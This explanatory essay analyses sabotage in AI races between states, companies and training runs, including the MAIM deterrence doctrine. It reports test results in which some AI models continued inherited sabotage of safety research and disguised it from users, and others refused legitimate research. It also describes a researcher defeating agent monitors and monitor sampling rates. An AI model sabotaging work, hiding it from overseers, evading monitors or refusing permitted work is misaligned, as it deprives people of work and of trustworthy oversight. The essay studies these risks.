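States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, add that much of the record is probably classified. Anyone asking whether states would also sabotage AI projects therefore has to rely mainly on strategic argument and simulation games.

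The best-known argument is that the threat of sabotage could deter states from making a bid for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

### Why a rival would not wait

According to this argument, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to act before it finds out whether its rival can control a superintelligent system, because either outcome threatens its survival. A system out of control would endanger everyone, while a rival that kept control might develop weapons that let it dominate other states, such as a missile defence good enough to cancel their nuclear deterrents.

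A state may also have little time to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research done by AI systems without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

They cite two precedents for drastic measures. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, so these are better examples of people considering prevention than of states carrying it out.

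Large AI projects are also vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still compromise it. A rival could start with espionage and move on to covert interference, open cyberattacks and finally physical force, though Hendrycks and colleagues think force would probably be unnecessary.

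In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites could easily spot such a facility and that China would not sit idle while the United States finished it. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that states should work to keep it stable. For example, states could tell each other how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them.

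MAIM is both a forecast and a set of proposals. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on the proposals, saying that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway and that agreed procedures would make this less dangerous. But a state's willingness to attack might not deter its rival.

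### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman of RAND and two colleagues object that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack. Suppose holding back is worth 0, a programme costs 10 and success is worth 100. If an attack only destroys the programme, racing is worthwhile if the chance of being stopped is below 90 per cent. If the attack also causes a further loss of 50, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. To deter a state, an attack aimed only at the project therefore has to be very likely to succeed. It has to be even more likely to succeed if the state fears that its rival is racing in secret, because holding back is then worth less than 0.

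Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and it would learn from small early attacks that worse might follow. If it still fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended. This is a reasonable case that sabotage would slow a race, which is a weaker claim than that the threat of sabotage would prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja also make the stronger claim, saying they doubt any state would race at all costs against such a response.

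Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) draw their closest comparison with Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert interference to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the claim that sabotage is feasible, but less so that it deters, because Hendrycks and Khoja still described those efforts as "ongoing" in 2025, long after Stuxnet. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

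Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that MAIM can work only if the main states already believe in it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, and that many American security analysts understand the danger. They assume that Chinese analysts do too.

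Political leaders, not analysts, decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI plan until August 2025, told TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Leaders who hold this view have little reason to attack a rival's project, and may not expect anyone to attack theirs.

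### Seeing what a rival is building

A state can't respond to a dangerous project it doesn't know about. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Jason Ross Arnold raises this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* and also worries that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard.

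Barnett and Scher express the problem in terms of breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must detect the breakout and respond within that time. If detection takes three months and preparing a response takes two, a breakout time of four months is too short. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high while advanced training requires many thousands of chips. But if a small amount of extra training on an existing model were enough, rivals might get no warning.

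Poor visibility can also lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose 5 in every 100 large training runs are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. For every 100 runs, they would flag 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged runs would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause a premature attack, but they say any race to superintelligence carries this danger and MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to be more open with each other. This argument is persuasive if states would attack on doubtful evidence even without MAIM, but if they would otherwise wait, a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response could make premature attacks more likely.

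### Doing enough damage

The attack must then set the project back far enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve as governments get involved and AI systems become able to find and fix software faults. They note that even in wartime, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since the victim may learn from each attack how to prevent the next.

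Some AI progress doesn't depend on large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that algorithms and chips would keep improving while states deterred each other from big projects. Eventually a developer could build a system more capable than today's best without a big data centre, so MAIM could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently.

Another problem with covert attacks is that the victim may not recognise them. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training results are hard to predict and a failure need not look like sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can be deterred without knowing who would attack it. That seems right, but the state does have to know that attacks happen, because if it blames a failure on a software bug, it will fix the bug and carry on.

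According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect an attack if any of its rivals finds the risk unacceptable. More rivals would then strengthen the deterrent. Konrad's argument about lobbying suggests the opposite, because each rival would prefer that another take the risk of attacking. This matters less while the United States and China are so far ahead, since neither could expect a third country to attack the other.

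### Agreeing on what triggers an attack

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that nuclear deterrence is effective partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI development has no comparably clear line. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague and propose intelligence recursion instead.

MIRI's David Abecassis objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. It would be harder to handle AI taking over research gradually, as it may, because a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when people were no longer necessary. At OpenAI, agents already put in more workdays than the human researchers, although people still have to step in on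 many of the longer tasks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable". But everyone would notice a power grid failure, while a recursion would take place inside a company's data centres, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether one had begun.

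Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying publicly in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". He promised to stay ahead but didn't tell China what the United States would attack. Chinese officials who took MAIM seriously might read that promise as a reason to prepare sabotage of their own.

### Keeping sabotage from leading to war

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if it could plainly see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

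Better defences could make escalation more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and covert interference stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. They describe a state that fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet there. Because of the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their projects, and they compare such an agreement to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

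The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, so it can wait as long as enough of its weapons would survive. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival finishes, and it may lose the chance if it waits. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and say critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Even so, a state that believes time is running out has a reason to strike early, which is the kind of pressure a secure nuclear arsenal is meant to remove.

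The two sides may also disagree about which of them is the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bidding for dominance is the act of aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. A state that thinks it is building AI to protect itself would presumably see the sabotage as the first attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to cause nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves further study, particularly as an emergency measure if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent.

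### Security that is strong, but not too strong

Barnett and Scher call their version of this situation "Threat of Sabotage", one of four possible futures they compare. In another, countries build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it to halt that development. The table gives their ratings of the risks. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

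| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt. But their rating for sabotage reflects a real trade-off, because sabotage reduces the risk of losing control by slowing development but increases the risk of war.

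The low rating for misuse depends on security at the main AI projects being strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state thieves, but weak enough for rival states to watch the projects and interfere with them. Companies would have to deliberately stay below the top step of the five-step security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use.

It is hard to see how a company could leave its models open to sabotage by states without exposing them to other threats. Criminals can exploit the same security flaws as states, and AI tools may give them skills that only states used to have. A state with enough access to corrupt a model can probably also steal it. Companies also want to protect their models for commercial reasons. Barnett and Scher ask how to expose AI projects to "the right actors" but don't answer the question.

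Countries could instead allow some monitoring, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare this to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which countries destroyed some of their existing warships. If AI systems that could automate AI research already existed, countries might have to delete those too, and it would be difficult to prove that no copies remained. With enough of these measures, the arrangement would closely resemble the off switch.

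Abecassis recounts in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, made an earlier proposal in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That attack would enforce an existing agreement, whereas under MAIM states may have to threaten each other before they have agreed on anything.

Barnett and Scher also warn that successful deterrence between states would not remove other dangers. Even if China and the United States could each credibly promise not to seek dominance, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

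### Why the same threat makes racing less attractive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more modestly that the possibility of sabotage makes racing less attractive, if rivals can keep the leader from getting far enough ahead to dominate them. This is one reason they rank racing alone no higher than mutual restraint in their payoff table. They only rank the outcomes and don't estimate how much sabotage reduces the value of winning.

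The argument assumes less than MAIM does, since it only requires a government considering a race to count sabotage among the risks. States don't have to agree on a trigger or a series of escalating responses, and an attack doesn't have to be certain. The government might then decide against racing, but it might also try to finish sooner or hide the project better. The conclusion that sabotage deters racing also assumes that saboteurs attack the state that races. If a racing state could sabotage a cautious one, holding back would also become less attractive, as it does when sabotage is added to RAND's two-country model.

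Slower development would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could also make AI more dangerous. States that deter each other will want AI systems that can prevail over a powerful adversary, and training for that may encourage the systems to seek power. They note that states would probably train AI to serve their own interests even without deterrence, and they leave open whether deterrence would increase or reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

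### What happened in 43 simulation games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about an AI race, which they drew on in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams played technology companies and the governments of countries such as China and the United States. In each turn, they chose where to direct their AI research and took up to two other actions of any kind, which they could keep secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

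Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Some of the other groups came from AI companies, insurance companies, think tanks and universities.

In the games, teams often tied in the race to the most advanced AI. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing side often took military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Stealing models or algorithms was one of the most common events across all the games.

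These results are more consistent with the forecast that a losing state would attack than with the claim that the threat of attack would deter the leader. In the games that ended in military action, the possibility of an attack had not stopped the winning side from advancing far enough to prompt one. However, the games predate the proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues, so they don't test how players would behave with clear warnings and agreed limits.

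The evidence is too limited to turn "often" into a probability. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. For the study, the three facilitators each listed the patterns they had noticed and then grouped them. They had also helped design the game, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed its stories in particular directions.

In a Paris game described by TIME, much depended on the rules and the moderator. When the US team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the game's 2027, a team released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity. The rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The game's creators admit that it is a flawed way to predict the future, and its moderator said he hoped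 players would leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things can go wrong.

Players also have much less to lose than governments, so the games may exaggerate how readily a real government would attack. A missile strike in the game kills nobody, and a losing team near the end has no future to protect. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, the benefit of letting players talk to each other disappeared in the last round for a similar reason.

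Such games are more useful for finding what a strategy has left out. After years of running one, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. Threats alone don't provide that guarantee. A state that stops its project because of a threat also needs some assurance that its rivals won't dominate it afterwards.

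Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 in which officials played out possible American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

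## What monitoring and enforcement can do

The threat of punishment deters a saboteur only if someone can notice the damage, trace it and impose a penalty. In the contest model, sabotage stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds what it adds to the saboteur's expected winnings. Suppose an attack raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the prize spread is 1,000, so the attack is worth 50. If the victim notices half of all attacks, traces 40 per cent of those, and gets half of the culprits punished, the saboteur has a 10 per cent chance of being punished. The penalty then has to exceed 500 to deter the attack, and this threshold doubles if the prize spread doubles.

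### Inside a company

An employer has the best chance of meeting this threshold, because it owns the computers, keeps the records and can dismiss the culprit. Limiting access shortens the list of suspects. If only six engineers can change the code that controls a training run, an investigator can start with them. A log records whose account made each change, which is good evidence as long as engineers can't edit the log or use each other's accounts.

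Review by a second person can stop a harmful change before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes mandatory human review of code before it enters shared codebases. Claude also reviews the code, but its objections don't block a change. Anthropic says it reviews security-related code much more consistently than code for early research, so an envious colleague would find it easier to sabotage early research.

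Repeating a run helps distinguish tampering from a bad idea. If an experiment fails but the same code works on other machines, something outside the code probably went wrong. If a saboteur changed the code, the repeat will fail too, and someone has to rebuild the experiment from its description. Companies can repeat small experiments in full, but for a large training run they can usually afford to repeat only short stretches from saved copies of the model.

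Damage that looks like an ordinary failed experiment is the hardest to attribute, because many research ideas fail anyway. Suppose 30 per cent of a researcher's experiments fail, and a colleague secretly ruins one in ten of those that would have succeeded. The failure rate rises to 37 per cent. Over 50 experiments, that means 18 or 19 failures instead of 15, but chance alone often moves the total by three in either direction. The researcher would need about 170 experiments before the difference could be distinguished from chance, and she still wouldn't know who was responsible.

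An investigator who finds the faulty line of code still has to show that its author meant to do harm, because honest researchers also choose bad datasets and introduce bugs. Tampering with code, as ByteDance alleges its former intern did, leaves a record, but bad advice to a colleague may not.

Dismissal may also be too small a penalty. Suppose a promotion is worth $500,000 and sabotage raises an engineer's chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, a gain of $50,000. If losing the job would cost the engineer $200,000, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter sabotage. If the promotion is worth $2 million, the gain rises to $200,000 and detection has to be certain. Paying staff partly in shares that they lose on dismissal would help, because the penalty then grows with the value of the company.

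### Tests of AI agents doing research

A developer can test an AI agent, unlike an employee, by staging hundreds of opportunities for sabotage and recording what the agent does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests on agents doing safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports an earlier round, which found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do research they described as inappropriate or concerning.

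UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* then expanded the tests and applied them to four newer Claude models. The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and had to finish a whole task without human help. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the results would threaten the model's own continued operation. Other language models searched the records for sabotage, and people checked their findings.

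A second test measured whether a model would continue sabotage already under way. The researchers had another model produce realistic records of an agent sabotaging its research, cut them off at various points, and gave them to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could then correct the problem or continue the sabotage. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued, the researchers also compared its private reasoning with what it told the user. The last column gives the share of those cases in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless.

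| Model | Started sabotage unprompted | Continued sabotage | Disguised the sabotage it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | – |

The zeros in the first column are reassuring, but they can't rule out rare sabotage. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model that sabotaged 1 per cent of its tasks would have about a 5 per cent chance of sabotaging none of the 297. Over 100,000 real tasks, it would sabotage about 1,000. The continuation test is less direct evidence, because few agents will inherit a half-finished act of sabotage, though this could happen when one model takes over another's work. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview disguised its conduct so much more often.

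All four models could also reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Someone would also have to notice sabotage in real work, and Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors often missed it in research records.

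The main limitation in applying these tests to a race between developers is that nobody told the model to beat a rival. Some models in the simulated conference sabotaged others far more often once they had allies to help.

### Claude in other developers' research

Anthropic has assessed the risk that Claude would sabotage research at other developers with enough resources to train leading AI systems. The February report lists this as one of eight ways sabotage could happen. Anthropic uses "sabotage" more broadly than economists do, to mean an AI model misusing its access within an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might do this in pursuit of a dangerous goal or by mistake.

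Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking this risk is low. First, Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, seemed to have no consistent goals that would lead it to attempt such sabotage. Second, the other developer would have a fairly good chance of noticing, from the model's written reasoning or from a clumsy action. Third, Anthropic's terms forbid other companies from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic rates the first two reasons as moderately strong and the third as weak, because privacy limits how well it can enforce its terms.

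The first reason depends partly on what Anthropic calls "very lightweight assessments" of how Claude would behave when working for another large developer. In tests, its models tended to speak more favourably of Anthropic and its leaders than of competitors, though Anthropic didn't think this amounted to a tendency to sabotage them. The second reason depends on customers reporting problems, because Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage among outside users. Both companies could easily miss a bug that looked like an honest mistake.

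METR reviewed an earlier and nearly identical text, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which excludes threats in which deliberate harm by people is central. The assessment therefore covers a model acting on its own, and would not have covered limits that Anthropic imposed, such as those in Claude Fable 5. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also accepted the argument about other developers, but wrote that the argument would be substantially weaker if a major competitor used Claude at scale, perhaps with poorer safeguards than Anthropic's. Anthropic had stated this caveat in 2025 but left it out of the new report.

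METR's larger doubt was about the tests of Claude's goals, because models can probably recognise artificial scenarios and METR had seen misconduct that Anthropic's assessment missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and 5 by the previous model, although the conditions were not identical. METR added that it would have been less confident in the low rating if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

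METR also recommended more monitoring inside Anthropic. At the time, an automatic monitor checked at least 10 per cent of most employees' prompts to Claude Code. If the monitor recognises half of the sabotage it checks, sampling 10 per cent of prompts would give it a 5 per cent chance of catching a single harmful act and a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a long campaign but poorly against one well-chosen bug. Checking every prompt, as METR would prefer, would raise the chance of catching a single act to 50 per cent.

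METR had access to the unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but the terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review. METR says this process only changed the wording of one minor point, and that it wants to remove the general veto in future. Readers can put some trust in that account, but a veto could matter much more if a reviewer found evidence of an attack on a competitor.

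Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also criticised the February report's separate assessment of automated research for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. If that happened, the incentive to sabotage a rival could grow well before anyone announced an automated researcher.

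### Between companies

A company can't inspect its competitor's records, so it has to look for signs of an attack in its own systems. Corrupted training data is one possible sign. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much of its training data, though not all of it, and checks samples by hand. It expects to catch most crude attempts to insert harmful material but doesn't claim to catch them all. It also warns that a skilled human attacker could plant detailed instructions that help a model evade its safeguards.

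A victim with evidence can use computer-crime law against the most obvious forms of sabotage. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and it lets many victims sue. Trade-secret law covers the theft of confidential information, so it may not apply to a saboteur who ruins a training run without copying anything. Once someone has detected sabotage, a lawsuit or criminal investigation can force the accused company to hand over records that the victim could not otherwise see.

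Contracts can cover conduct that is not a crime. A developer that buys access to a rival's model could require the rival to disclose any deliberate limit on the help the model gives. Such a clause would have addressed the original complaint about Fable 5, if customers had had the bargaining power to get it. The customer would still have to discover a hidden limit before it could enforce the clause.

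The usual legal penalties don't grow with the prize. Suppose winning the race is worth $100 billion more than losing it, and an attack raises the attacker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The attack is then worth $5 billion, so if the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion to deter it. Compensation normally depends on what the victim lost. If the attack ruined $300 million of work, even triple damages would come to only $900 million. Prison may deter better, because the executive who orders the attack risks his own freedom for a prize that goes mostly to shareholders.

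Outside auditors could raise the chance of detecting sabotage, but most current proposals would have them look for corner-cutting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. An audit of this kind could uncover an agent that was attacking a competitor without its developer's knowledge. It would be less likely to find an attack that managers had ordered, because they could withhold the evidence from the auditor.

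An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for a longer period, would be harder to mislead. METR has tried this at Anthropic, where, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks testing the software that monitors AI agents, with access to internal systems. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models, which do much of their planning in writing that a monitor can read, whereas a human saboteur can plan without writing anything down.

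In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators across the industry. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. The evaluators would mainly check whether a company was following its own safety rules. They could also help investigate sabotage if those at the victim and the suspected company could compare what they saw, since the victim's systems would show the damage and the suspect's might hold evidence of the plan. Confidentiality agreements like METR's could prevent this unless the companies agreed to an exception in advance.

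The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also deals mainly with corner-cutting. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord, whose provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might find sabotage while checking the controls, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds no legal penalty for sabotage.

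City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, about attempts to copy their models by distillation. They could use the same channel to report corrupted datasets or tampered software. This would help most against an attack on something they all relied on, because one company's discovery would protect the rest. It would help less if the saboteur were a member and learned which of its methods the others had noticed.

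Amodei also proposed that companies coordinate the pace of AI development, which competition law may make difficult. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could be one. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument that competition itself was dangerous.

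A government rule that applied to every developer would avoid most of this problem. Companies could probably also agree on common audits more safely than on a common release date, because each could still set its own pace. An agreement not to attack each other's training runs should cause the least difficulty, since such attacks are already illegal.

### Between states

A state that ordered an attack would control the police and courts that might otherwise investigate it. Other states can respond with sanctions, chip export controls or sabotage of their own. They could also reduce the motive for sabotage by agreeing to limit AI training, provided each could verify that the others were complying.

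Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check. A state could compare the number of advanced chips another country had bought with the number it declared, and use satellites to look for undeclared data centres. At one kilowatt per chip, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. It is harder to check what the chips are used for, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Verification would therefore also need records from the chips, or inspectors who could compare the site's logs with its declared work.

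Whistleblowers could report what monitoring equipment doesn't show, such as a secret project or a false log. They could also help detect sabotage, because an attack on a foreign AI project would need planners and engineers, any of whom could report it. Their value depends on whether they can reach foreign inspectors safely, which may not be possible in an authoritarian state or on a classified project.

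Using several methods together could compensate for weaknesses in each. If chip records, inspectors and whistleblowers each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 87.5 per cent. But a government that hid a data centre from inspectors would probably also keep its chips off the records and choose loyal staff, so the real chance would be lower.

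Barnett and Scher's May 2025 research agenda suggests that much of the groundwork for such verification was still missing. Its roughly 400 questions include which computing power governments would have to monitor after a halt, how to check that known chips were not breaking it, how controls on chips could support a long moratorium, and how viable it is to govern AI through computing power. They treat these as open research problems rather than details that states could settle during a negotiation, so a state that needed to verify an agreement now would have to accept considerable uncertainty.

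Even after that research, verification could fail if dangerous systems came to need far fewer chips. Inspection can also make sabotage easier. An inspector may learn things about a data centre that would help an attacker, and a monitoring device attached to the chips could give the attacker another way in. States would therefore want devices that both sides could examine and that revealed as little as possible beyond whether a state was complying.

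The penalty threshold is hardest to meet between states that expect a decisive advantage, because sanctions imposed after the race may not hurt the winner. Barnett and Scher ask whether credible promises of non-aggression or a share of AI's benefits could help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. Either would narrow the prize spread by making losing less frightening, although a promise to share benefits after winning would also be hard to enforce.

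### In training

A developer has more control over competition between training attempts than anyone has over competition between companies or states, because it writes the rules and can remove the opportunity for sabotage. It can do this by isolating the attempts from each other, but as the Hugging Face incident showed, the isolation has to cover shared services that nobody thought of as channels. A developer could test for such channels by having one attempt try to leave a harmless marker and checking whether the marker turns up in another.

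When a developer wants agents to learn to work together, it has to let them interact during training. It can then score the team's result, so that an agent gains nothing when a teammate fails. The developer would still have to keep competing teams apart.

Scoring attempts independently of each other removes the motive for sabotage. Group-relative training compares each attempt with the average score of its group. A developer could instead compare it with the average score on that task from an earlier training cycle, so that an attempt could not raise its own advantage by ruining others in its group. The earlier average would be somewhat out of date as the model improved, which could make training less efficient. The change still seems worthwhile where attempts might be able to interfere with each other, but unnecessary where they solve mathematics problems on separate machines.

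Developers can also look for bad incentives before training begins. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 read the code for each of its reinforcement-learning tasks and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the task was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No task scored above 18. The scan failed on 4 per cent of tasks, according to METR, and people did a basic check of those. The scan's published instructions cover gaining resources, influence and control, but not specifically damaging another attempt. Adding this would take little work. METR also recommends scanning with several different models, because one model may consistently miss the same problem.

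Full logs that the agents can't alter let a developer find sabotage that got past these safeguards, provided somebody reads them. If the developer also uses the logs to punish misconduct during training, the model may learn to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well. Anthropic says it avoided directly training Opus 4.6 to look good to the monitors it used for detecting sabotage. A developer that wants to penalise misconduct in training could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check the result.

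The developer can set the penalty as high as it likes, so here the penalty can rise with the prize, at least in principle. Suppose honest attempts score 0.5 on average, while sabotage scores 1 unless the developer catches it, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A penalty score below −4 makes sabotage worse than honest work on average. If the prize doubles, the developer can double the penalty at no expense.

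The monitor's accuracy then limits how well penalties work. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest attempts, the penalty score has to be below −4.5. If it flags only 1 per cent of both sabotage and honest attempts, no penalty is large enough, because a larger penalty lowers the expected score of both equally. For training attempts, preventing contact and removing the reward for a rival's failure are therefore safer than relying on punishment.
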